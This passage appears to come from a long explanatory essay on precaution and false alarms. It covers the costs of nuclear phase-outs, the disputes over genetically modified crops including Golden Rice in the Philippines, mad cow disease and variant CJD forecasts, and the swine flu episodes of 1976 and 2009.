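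A rough calculation for Germany shows how much this uncertainty matters. The closures in the study removed about ten reactors' worth of capacity. At the observed rate of one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, ten reactors would have an accident about every 670 years. For avoiding that accident to justify even the lowest estimated cost of the closures, €3 billion a year, the accident would have to cost about €2 trillion. The Japanese government puts the cost of Fukushima at around ¥23 trillion, or less than €200 billion. At the worst accident rate in the range, it would have to cost about €700 billion, close to the highest private estimate for Fukushima, ¥81 trillion.

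The closures therefore look justified only if the accident rate is very high, the harm from replacement power is at the low end and an accident costs several times the official figure for Fukushima. Jarvis likewise concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify the closures. Fukushima could have been worse, though. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission outlined a scenario in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave.

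Opponents were right that reactors could melt down, but they exaggerated when they predicted enough deaths to make nuclear power more dangerous than coal. The clearest mistake was to close working reactors while coal plants were still running. It is much less certain that stopping new reactors did comparable harm, because many would have been too expensive to finish anyway.

### Reversals since 2025

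Several governments have relaxed their policies against nuclear power, with limited results so far. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and two reactors may run until 2035, but three older ones closed in 2025. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, days after legislators had voted to allow longer licences. In an August referendum, about 74 per cent of voters favoured a restart, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again, but the country has no working reactors and new ones would take years to build.

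Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called the nuclear phase-out a mistake, but the owners are dismantling the plants. Restarting a reactor is more practical where the equipment is still in place. In January 2026 TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the fifteenth Japanese reactor to return to service since the disaster. In 2025 American regulators allowed the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan to prepare to run it again, three years after what was meant to be a permanent shutdown.

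## The backlash against genetically modified crops

Breeders have always altered crops by crossing them, but in the 1980s scientists learned to insert single genes, often from unrelated species, into plants. American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996. Opponents warned that GM food could make people ill, that the crops would harm wildlife and produce resistant pests, and that a few companies would control the seed supply. Their campaigns helped keep nearly all GM crops out of European fields and slowed the adoption of some in Africa and Asia. As with nuclear power, supporters of the technology then raised an alarm about the precautions, which they blamed for hunger, blindness and death.

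### Two farming traits and a vitamin

Bt crops carry a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium, and make one of its proteins. When certain insects eat the plant, the protein binds to receptors in their gut and kills them by opening holes in the gut wall. People lack these receptors and digest the protein. Organic farmers had already sprayed the bacterium on crops for decades.

Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to make some of the building blocks of protein. The GM crops have a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate doesn't block, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

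Golden Rice is meant to help the people who eat it by giving them beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene, but not in the grain. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported that they had added genes that make the grain produce it. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within a year of losing their sight, according to World Health Organization figures cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

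*Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the rice's developers, describes its first farm harvests there. It reports that the cooked rice contained about 2.5 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and that a cup would supply 30 to 50 per cent of a young child's average requirement for vitamin A. A rough calculation supports this. A 160-gram cup would contain 400 micrograms of beta-carotene. In a study of five American adults, the body made about one microgram of vitamin A from every four micrograms of beta-carotene in Golden Rice. At that rate, a cup would give a child 100 micrograms of vitamin A, just under half of the 210 that American nutritionists set as the average requirement at ages one to three. At the twelve-to-one ratio they usually assume for food, the share would be only 16 per cent.

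### From Pusztai's potatoes to Séralini's rats

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes, which were never on sale, contained a snowdrop protein that kills insects. Pusztai blamed the genetic modification because ordinary potatoes mixed with the same protein did not have the same effects. But the GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in their starch and protein, so the comparison could not show which difference was responsible. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the work flawed in design, execution and analysis. In 1999 *The Lancet* published part of the work, in which rats in groups of six ate the potatoes for ten days. The paper reported changes in the rats' gut lining.

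The next scare concerned monarch butterflies, whose caterpillars eat only milkweed, a plant that often grows in and around maize fields. In May 1999 the Cornell entomologist John Losey and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize. Within four days 44 per cent of the caterpillars on those leaves had died, while all those on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen survived. The result was plausible, since Bt maize is designed to kill caterpillars. But Losey's team had not measured the dose, and the laboratory experiment could not establish how much pollen caterpillars ate in the wild.

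Several research teams answered that question in field studies published together in 2001. Milkweed in maize fields carried an average of about 170 pollen grains per square centimetre, and pollen from the two most common types of Bt maize had no short-term effect on caterpillars even above 1,000 grains per square centimetre. A third type was much more toxic, but farmers grew it on less than 2 per cent of maize land and its makers soon withdrew it. In a later study, about 24 per cent fewer caterpillars became adults after longer exposure to Bt pollen. Only about 2.4 per cent of the breeding population would be exposed for that long, so the whole population would shrink by about 0.6 per cent (0.024 × 0.24).

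Herbicide-tolerant crops may have done monarchs more harm than the insect-resistant corn that Losey's experiment drew attention to. They let farmers spray weedkiller over a growing crop, which also killed the milkweed that monarch caterpillars eat. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that milkweed in the Midwest fell by 58 per cent between 1999 and 2010. Researchers still disagree about how much the loss of milkweed contributed to the butterfly's decline.

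StarLink was a Bt maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed, because its protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, as some allergens do. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found it in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, and the Centers for Disease Control investigated 28 people whose symptoms could have been an allergic reaction. Blood tests found no sign of allergy to the protein, although they could not completely rule it out. The health scare was probably false, but the campaigners had exposed a real failure in the system regulators relied on, in which farmers and grain handlers were supposed to keep StarLink separate from maize meant for food.

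In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a two-year study of rats that had eaten a herbicide-tolerant maize, drunk water containing Roundup, or both. He reported more tumours and earlier deaths than in the control rats, and included frightening pictures. But his rats belonged to a strain that often develops tumours in old age, and each group contained only ten rats of each sex.

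Small groups can produce alarming results by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all the rats would develop tumours anyway. In a group of ten, there is about a 17 per cent chance that seven or more will develop them. Séralini had nine treated groups of each sex, and with nine groups there is an 82 per cent chance that this will happen in at least one. The harm in his study also did not rise steadily with the dose. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 because the results were inconclusive, though its editor found no fraud. Another journal republished it in 2014. In a later EU-funded study, researchers fed the same kind of maize to groups of 50 rats of each sex for two years and found no harm.

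By then the paper had influenced policy. Kenya's cabinet banned GM food seven weeks after the paper appeared, and the health minister cited it. The ban lasted until October 2022, according to Kershen's *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* (2025).

### How the National Academies assessed the food

A US National Academies committee examined more than 900 studies for its 2016 report, *Genetically Engineered Crops*. Chemical analyses had found some differences between GM and ordinary varieties, but most were within the range found among ordinary varieties. Many feeding trials were too small to be conclusive, but livestock records covered far more animals and showed no decline in health after American farmers switched largely to GM feed.

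The committee also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It looked at cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney and coeliac disease, autism and food allergies, and found no differences suggesting that GM food had caused any of them. It concluded that there was no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food.

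A small or rare effect would not show up in national trends, just as cancer records could not settle the dispute over Alar. But the evidence is good enough to call the warning of widespread illness a false alarm for the crops people have been eating. A crop with a new trait would need its own tests, as StarLink did.

Some official bodies had expected a worse outcome. Holdrege, in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, quotes a 2013 report in which the European Environment Agency compared GM crops with asbestos and said that "early indications of harm are just emerging". The National Academies' review did not support this warning for health, but the critics had a much stronger case on resistance.

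### Resistant pests and expensive seed

The history of DDT made it predictable that insects would evolve resistance to Bt crops, and American regulators tried to delay it. They required farmers to plant some ordinary crops nearby as a refuge where susceptible insects could survive. An insect often needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive a strong dose of Bt. If one in 1,000 copies of the gene is resistant, only about one insect in a million will inherit two resistant copies. When that insect mates with a susceptible one from the refuge, their offspring each inherit only one resistant copy and die on the Bt crop.

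The method worked where farmers followed it. Farmers in the south-western United States planted refuges against the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, and later released sterile moths. In 2018 the government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas. Indian farmers mostly neglected refuges, and the pink bollworm there became resistant. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and his colleagues reviewed 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops and found that resistance had reduced the crops' usefulness in 26.

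Herbicide-resistant weeds were a clearer failure, because the industry had dismissed the warning about them. In 1997 Monsanto scientists argued in a journal article that weeds were unlikely to develop resistance to the herbicide glyphosate in the field. Farmers then sprayed it on the same land year after year. By the mid-2000s a resistant form of Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed, was spreading through cotton fields in the American South, and many growers went back to older herbicides, ploughing or weeding by hand.

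The fear that a few companies would control seed also had a sound basis. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that two companies supplied the seed for 72 per cent of American maize land and 66 per cent of soybean land in 2018–20. Between 1990 and 2020, seed prices for crops grown mainly with GM traits rose by 463 per cent, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose by 56 per cent. Patents and mergers explain much of the concentration, and part of the price increase paid for better seed. Opposition to GM crops may also have helped the largest companies by adding to regulatory costs. An industry survey in 2011 put the average cost of bringing a new trait to market at $136 million, including $35 million for regulatory work, which few universities or small firms could afford.

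### Europe's moratorium and the rules of 2026

GM soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, so official assurances about food carried little weight. The European Union approved no new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until stricter rules were in place. This moratorium was never written into law. It ended in May 2004, when the EU approved the import of a Bt sweetcorn after making labelling and tracing compulsory.

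The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on GM approvals. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay and that six member countries had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The moratorium was already over by then, and the ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew.

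EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a Bt maize approved in 1998, according to Kershen, an American law professor who favours the technology. The EU has nevertheless authorised more than 70 GM foods and feeds, and its livestock farmers depend on imported GM feed. Most European shops avoid GM ingredients, so Europeans consume much of the imported GM harvest indirectly, through meat, milk and eggs.

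In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM law also covered plants made by gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA. Plants that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals remained exempt because those methods had a long safety record. In 2025 Kershen saw no foreseeable end to the European deadlock over biotechnology, but EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new rules that December. National governments approved the text in April 2026, and Parliament adopted it on 17 June.

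The regulation covers what the EU calls new genomic techniques, or NGTs. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, it creates two categories:

- NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plants count as conventional, and only seed and other planting material needs a label.
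- NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, and member states may ban their cultivation.

Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, so the two traits that made GM crops commercially successful remain under the stricter rules. So does Golden Rice, because it contains genes from maize and a bacterium. Organic farmers may not use either category of NGT plant. The regulation also does little about who controls seed. Some legislators wanted to restrict patents on these plants, but the final text only requires developers to disclose the patents, according to *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation* (Shaw, 2026). The new system is expected to apply from mid-2028, according to *Noi tehnici genomice*, a Romanian news report by Calea Europeană.

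### Zambia refuses food aid

In 2002, drought left more than two million Zambians in need of food, and the United States offered maize that included GM grain. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it and called it poison. His government also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain, that it would cross with local maize, and that Europe would then reject Zambian exports. Several neighbouring countries accepted the aid on condition that it was milled first, which made planting impossible, but Zambia refused even the milled maize.

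Milling the maize would have prevented cross-pollination. There was little evidence that it was poisonous, since Americans had been eating genetically modified maize for six years, though Zambians ate far more maize than Americans did. Critics of Zambia's refusal predicted mass starvation, but the famine did not occur because the World Food Programme found other grain and the next harvest was better. Nobody has established how many people died because of the refusal, if any did. Zambia's mistake was less dangerous partly because other donors and suppliers made up the shortfall, much as Italy's late start on Y2K was safer because others had already done the work.

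### Estimates of what caution cost

Any estimate of lost benefits depends on how much GM crops help the farmers who grow them. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, economists at Göttingen, combined the results of 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014). On average, adopting a GM crop raised yields by 22 per cent and profits by 68 per cent, and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent.

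The averages combine very different results. Yields rose by about 25 per cent with insect resistance but only 9 per cent with herbicide tolerance, which did not significantly reduce the amount of pesticide used. Gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers often lose more of the crop to insects. Bt prevents losses to insects, so it adds little in a year with few pests or where farmers already spray effectively. Neither trait makes a plant grow faster. Many of the studies compared farmers who had chosen GM seed with those who had not, and those who chose it may already have been better farmers. The National Academies found no sign that GM traits had sped up the long-term rise in American yields.

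A useful trait can also fail in a poor variety. Burkina Faso adopted Bt cotton in 2008 but had abandoned it by 2016 because the fibres were shorter than those of local cotton and sold for less.

In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), Justus Wesseler, David Zilberman and two colleagues estimated the harm done by delaying improved crops. Their model, which builds on Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about irreversible decisions, treats a delay as worthwhile only if the risks it might avoid are greater than the benefits lost in the meantime. For an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria, they calculated that each year of delay cost $33 million to $46 million and led to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The range for deaths is wide because it is uncertain how many deaths a larger harvest would prevent. The figures also assume that farmers would get the seed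 and adopt it at the expected rate. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019.

The best-known estimate concerns Golden Rice in India, which went a decade without approval despite its expected health benefits. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life. They calculated that the government must have acted as if approval carried costs of at least $199 million a year, and took that figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

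The assumed benefit of 1.4 million years of healthy life over ten years is modest. An earlier study had estimated that India lost 2.3 million such years annually to vitamin A deficiency, so the benefit is only about 6 per cent of ten years of losses at that rate. The assumption that Golden Rice was ready is weaker, because no breeder had finished a variety for India's regulators to approve.

### Why Golden Rice was late

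The 2000 version of Golden Rice contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use. A better version followed in 2005, but breeders still had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In trials in 2012 and 2013, the International Rice Research Institute's chosen line yielded less than local varieties, and the institute switched to another. In 2017 Haritha Bollinedi and other Indian researchers reported a reason for the low yields. The inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes, so when they bred the first line into the Indian variety Swarna, the plants were stunted and had pale leaves.

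Protesters destroyed a Philippine test plot of Golden Rice in 2013, but by most accounts the crop's poor yields set the project back more. The review *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* reports that 133 Nobel laureates nevertheless called on Greenpeace in 2016 to end its campaign against GM crops, particularly Golden Rice.

Potrykus blamed the regulations more than the protesters. Each insertion of the genes needs its own safety file, so developers had to commit early to a single line, and a bad choice set them back years. The complaint is fair, but it also means that nobody can neatly divide the delay between breeding and regulation. Blaming campaigners for every year of delay since 2000 certainly gives too high a death toll.

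Opponents' responsibility is much clearer after 2021. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body that developed the rice with IRRI, notes that regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat. Farmers planted 38 hectares in 2022 and 117 in the wet season of 2023. As the pilot expanded, its average yield fell from 3.9 to 3.2 tonnes a hectare, compared with a national average of just over 4.

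In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others asked the courts to intervene. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant. Bautista reports in the *Inquirer* that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The judges required government agencies to prove the crops safe first, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do. Few new foods could reach the market by that standard. The court treated disagreement among experts as evidence of grave danger, and did not weigh that danger against the known harm of vitamin A deficiency, which affects about 2 million Filipino children under five.

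The immediate loss was small. At 3.2 tonnes a hectare, the 2023 wet-season crop would have yielded about 240 tonnes of milled rice, enough to feed about 2,000 people for a year. The ruling mainly stopped the programme from expanding and from testing whether the rice reduces deficiency among people who eat it every day.

The same court narrowed its order in August 2024 to make clear that it covered only these two crops, the Inquirer reported, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court had reversed itself on GM crops in July 2016, when it lifted a halt to field trials and imports that it had imposed seven months earlier, according to USDA's *Philippine Supreme Court Reverses Decision* (2016). It was still reviewing PhilRice's appeal in December 2025, and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo*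 (2025). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (June 2026) refers to "Supreme Court rulings" against the two crops but gives no dates, and the phrase may refer to the Court of Appeals' decisions.

Filipino farmers grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares. ISAAA, a group that promotes the technology, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. MASIPAG has called for the rice's immediate suspension, arguing that malnutrition comes from poverty and that higher wages and more varied farming would do more to cure it.

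## Mad cow disease and swine flu

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It had already weakened Europeans' trust in official assurances when GM food arrived. Critics accused British ministers of playing down the danger to people for years. Governments have also faced accusations of exaggerating danger. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. When a swine flu epidemic did occur in 2009, critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating it.

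### How cattle feed spread BSE

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. Most scientists believe that prions cause it. A prion is a misfolded version of a protein that healthy brain cells make. When it meets a normal copy, the normal copy takes on the same wrong shape, so the fault can multiply without a virus or bacterium. According to a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, the body's enzymes cannot easily break down the misfolded protein, so it builds up in clumps in the brain. Ordinary cooking does not reliably destroy it either.

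Farmers unknowingly spread mad cow disease through feed. Rendering companies boiled down slaughterhouse waste, including the remains of cattle, and sold the dried protein as meat and bone meal, which farmers fed to calves. One infected cow could contaminate feed for many others. Infected cattle usually took about five years to show symptoms, and most went to slaughter before then, so they looked healthy when they entered the food supply.

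From 18 July 1988 the government banned giving cattle and sheep feed made from either animal. Reported cases of BSE kept rising until 1992, when there were about 37,000, because most of the infected cattle had eaten contaminated feed years earlier. Cattle feed also continued to be contaminated after the ban, because mills still used meat and bone meal in pig and poultry feed, often made on the same equipment as cattle feed. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed BSE. The government did not ban meat and bone meal from all farm animal feed until 1996.

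### How a "remote" risk became an assurance of safety

In 1988 ministers asked a working party under the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood to assess the danger. It reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote. John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, summarised its reasoning for Parliament in March (Hansard, 1989). He said that scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, had existed in Britain for over 200 years without any evidence that people caught it. He also passed on the working party's warning that the implications would be serious if its assessment was wrong.

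The comparison with scrapie was weaker than it sounded. The working party suspected BSE was scrapie that had crossed from sheep into cattle, and a disease that had just infected one new species might infect another.

The warning soon disappeared from official answers. On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked about the danger of eating cattle that had BSE but did not yet show signs. According to Hansard, a junior minister replied only that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, according to the Southwood report. This did not address the question. Southwood's group had recommended destroying visibly sick cattle and keeping certain organs out of baby food, but not removing the brains and spinal cords of apparently healthy cattle from everybody else's food.

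MacGregor announced that wider ban in June 1989, and it took effect in England and Wales in November. It was one of the most important protections for the public, but according to Hansard, he repeated that the risk was remote before introducing the ban "as a matter of extreme prudence". This reassurance made the ban less effective, because slaughterhouse workers and inspectors who believed it had little reason to treat the ban as vital. In 1995 government vets were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

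In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a disease like BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so this was evidence against the comparison with scrapie that the working party had relied on. The chief medical officer still said that British beef was safe for everyone to eat, and John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, tried to feed a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras.

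The microbiologist Richard Lacey was one of the few scientists who warned publicly that people could catch BSE. He called for the slaughter of every infected herd and said that, at worst, Britain could lose virtually a generation of people. A parliamentary committee ridiculed him. He was right that the disease could infect people, but the death toll was far below his worst case.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a human prion disease. CJD usually strikes older people, but all ten patients were under 42. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. Britain then destroyed millions of older cattle, and the crisis cost taxpayers several billion pounds.

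### What the Phillips inquiry found

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry that reported in October 2000. He found that the government had not deliberately lied. Ministers and officials believed their assurances and feared that frank discussion would cause irrational panic. "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", the report concluded, according to The Independent. But he said the reassurances had misled the public. He criticised expert committees for watering down their assessments to avoid alarm, and recommended that governments take precautions against a new disease even while the danger to people is uncertain.

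The European Environment Agency's history *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* notes that officials' options when BSE appeared ranged from modest controls to complete eradication, and that the more protective measures were likely to cost more. But a few useful measures were cheap. Suppose officials had put the chance that BSE could kill people at only 1 per cent, and the deaths if it could at 10,000. The expected toll would have been 100 deaths. Brain and spinal cord had little commercial value, so removing them would have been worthwhile even with a 99 per cent chance that BSE could not kill people.

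The judgement that the risk was "remote" was therefore a poor reason to wait. The offal ban came 16 months after the feed ban, and modellers now estimate that human exposure peaked in 1989. The warning that BSE could infect people was right, and officials denied it for too long.

### Why the largest forecasts were wrong

Britain has recorded 178 of the world's 232 cases of the new disease, variant CJD. British deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, according to *Epidemiological characteristics of human prion diseases*. Half the British patients were 27 or younger when symptoms began, and patients typically lived for another 14 months. The last known British patient died in 2016.

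In August 2000 the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and her colleagues calculated in *Predicted vCJD Mortality in Great Britain* that the eventual total could be anywhere from 63 to 136,000. The true figure is within that range, but the range was too wide to offer much guidance, and newspapers preferred to quote the upper end. Ghani's team had said that so large an epidemic was possible only if people typically carried the infection for more than 60 years before becoming ill.

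The incubation period mattered so much because modellers had to estimate total deaths by dividing the deaths so far by the share of cases that had already appeared. About 55 people had died in Britain by the end of 1999, ten years after exposure peaked. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the incubation period averaged 12 years among the most susceptible people, with a standard deviation of 3.4 years. With that distribution, about 30 per cent of cases would appear within ten years, so 55 deaths would imply about 180 in total. If the incubation period were long enough that only one case in 2,000 appeared within ten years, the same 55 deaths would imply 110,000.

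Early in the epidemic, researchers could not firmly rule out the longer incubation period from the death figures. Kuru, a prion disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught by eating dead relatives at funerals, has sometimes taken more than 50 years to appear. But the range of forecasts narrowed quickly as deaths levelled off. In 2001 Alain-Jacques Valleron and his colleagues in France forecast a total of 205 British cases, with an upper limit of 403.

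Genetics also limited the toll. Each person has two copies of the gene for the prion protein. At a position called codon 129, each copy codes for one of two building blocks, methionine (M) or valine (V). About 40 per cent of people of European ancestry have two M copies, and all but one of the genetically tested patients with a definite diagnosis were in this group. Cattle prions may also have difficulty infecting people at all. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a review of recent research, suggests that this could explain why the epidemic was so small after such widespread exposure.

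The feed and offal bans prevented deaths too. Without the feed ban, each generation of infected cattle would have kept infecting the next, and without the offal ban people would have kept eating the most infectious tissue. But the bans don't explain why the upper forecast made in 2000 was so far from the actual toll, because Ghani's team had already allowed for them. The team had also counted only people with two M copies. The very large forecasts were wrong mainly because they required a much longer incubation period than the disease turned out to have, so the difference between 136,000 and 178 is not the number of lives the bans saved.

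### The appendix surveys

Some people may carry variant CJD without symptoms, and their number remains uncertain. Abnormal prion protein collects in the appendix and tonsils as well as the brain, so researchers looked for it in tissue that surgeons had removed for other reasons. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) describes an early survey that found 3 positive samples among 11,246 appendixes, or about one in 3,700. Tests on 85,000 tonsils with a different method found none, although closer examination of 10,000 of them turned up one possible positive.

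A larger survey published in 2013 found abnormal protein in about one appendix in 2,000. If that rate held across Britain, about 30,000 people would be carriers, well over 100 for every known case of the disease. According to *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population*, the rate unexpectedly did not differ by year of birth and was higher in people with two V copies, none of whom had developed variant CJD.

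Researchers then tested two comparison groups that BSE should not have affected. They found abnormal protein both in appendixes removed before 1980 and in those from people born after 1996, when stricter food controls were in place. People may have been exposed to BSE for longer than anyone realised, or the test may detect something unrelated to it. Either way, the surveys do not establish that 30,000 Britons will fall ill.

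In 2010, Garske and Ghani forecast a median of 390 further cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000, allowing for many silent carriers who might infect others through blood. Only about 11 have followed. The forecast covered many decades, so a few late cases would not be surprising, but a large second wave now seems very unlikely. Roberts and colleagues put the chance of no further British cases at 48 per cent and forecast an average of 2.7. Even their pessimistic scenario results in only 65, and would require doctors to have missed several cases already.

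Doctors may have missed a few cases of variant CJD, but they are unlikely to have missed many. Specialists can diagnose the disease with certainty only by examining the brain, and the share of suspected CJD patients who receive an autopsy has fallen from 70 to 80 per cent two decades ago to below 10 per cent. The one confirmed patient who did not have two M copies of the prion protein gene had symptoms more like those of ordinary CJD.

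Some precautions have clearly been worthwhile. Three people developed variant CJD after blood transfusions in the 1990s, but there have been no known transmissions from blood donated since 1999, when Britain began removing white cells from donations. Other measures are harder to justify now. Roberts and colleagues point out that disposable instruments for removing tonsils may cause more surgical complications than reusable ones, and that restrictions on British plasma reduced the supply of medicines made from it. Britain and the United States have relaxed several of their rules on blood and plasma.

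### From Fort Dix to a national vaccination campaign

In 1976, American officials wanted to avoid reacting too late. That February, a young army recruit named David Lewis died of influenza at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Laboratories found that he had a strain related to a pig virus, and blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught the same strain. Scientists then believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Most Americans under 50 had no antibodies against the strain.

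The government took less than six weeks to decide. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), sent his superiors a memo in March recommending vaccination for the whole country. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts and announced that the government would try to vaccinate every American. Congress soon provided $135 million.

Nobody found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix that spring, and it did not appear during the southern hemisphere's winter, but preparations continued. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against claims for side effects, so Congress made the government liable in August. Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections. Their deaths were probably coincidental, since some elderly people die every day and clinics were vaccinating large numbers of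 them, but several states suspended the programme.

In November doctors in Minnesota reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Most patients recover, but some die or remain disabled. As other states reported cases, the CDC found that the syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. The government halted the campaign on 16 December. In 1979 Lawrence Schonberger and his colleagues estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases among 40 million people.

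### One decision that should have been several

Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to study what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they argued that officials had decided more in March than they needed to. Sencer had combined decisions with different deadlines into a single choice between going ahead and doing nothing.

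| Decision | When officials had to make it |
|---|---|
| Order the vaccine | In spring, because manufacturers needed months to grow the virus in eggs |
| Arrange clinics and legal liability | In summer, before manufacturers delivered the doses |
| Begin vaccinating | In autumn, or on the first evidence of spread |
| Continue vaccinating | At regular intervals, as reports of flu and side effects came in |

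Russell Alexander, an adviser to the CDC, had asked in March what evidence would persuade the government to store the vaccine instead of using it, but he did not get a clear answer. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, and that immunity takes about two weeks to develop. This was a serious argument against relying entirely on a stockpile, but officials could have accepted it without deciding in March what they would do in October.

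The advisers also never stated how likely they thought a pandemic was. When Neustadt and Fineberg asked them later, their estimates ranged from about 2 to 20 per cent. A rough calculation shows why a number would have helped. Suppose a pandemic like that of 1957 would have killed one American in 2,000, or 20,000 of the 40 million who received the vaccine, and that vaccinating them in advance would have prevented 70 per cent of those deaths, or 14,000. If stockpiled vaccine would have arrived too late to prevent half of those 14,000 deaths, vaccinating early would save 7,000 more lives than waiting if a pandemic came. If about 5 per cent of the 400 extra Guillain-Barré patients died, early vaccination would kill 20 people whether or not a pandemic came. Counting only deaths, early vaccination would therefore be better if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.3 per cent.

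By that measure the advisers were right in March to take the threat seriously, since even their lowest estimate was well above the threshold. Their mistake was not planning to estimate the chance again later. By October, after eight months in which the virus had not spread, the chance might have been above or below 0.3 per cent, and a new estimate would also have had to include the financial cost and the possibility of unknown side effects. Ordering the vaccine was a reasonable precaution that turned out not to be needed, but promising in March to give it to everyone would have been a bad decision even if no vaccinated person had fallen ill.

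The forecast of a swine flu pandemic was a false alarm. The virus disappeared before the vaccine was ready, so vaccination cannot be the reason no pandemic followed.

### The dispute over the 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 laboratories identified another new influenza virus of pig origin in patients in California, and Mexico was already reporting severe cases. This one spread around the world, and on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported infections, WHO declared a pandemic. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said she expected the pandemic to be moderate in severity.

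Laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths, and critics began to ask whether there had been a pandemic at all. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German physician and politician, called it a false pandemic that drug companies had promoted for profit. Critics noticed that WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page about a month before the declaration. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on stockpiling flu drugs had also done paid work for the drugs' manufacturers. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which made the suspicion worse.

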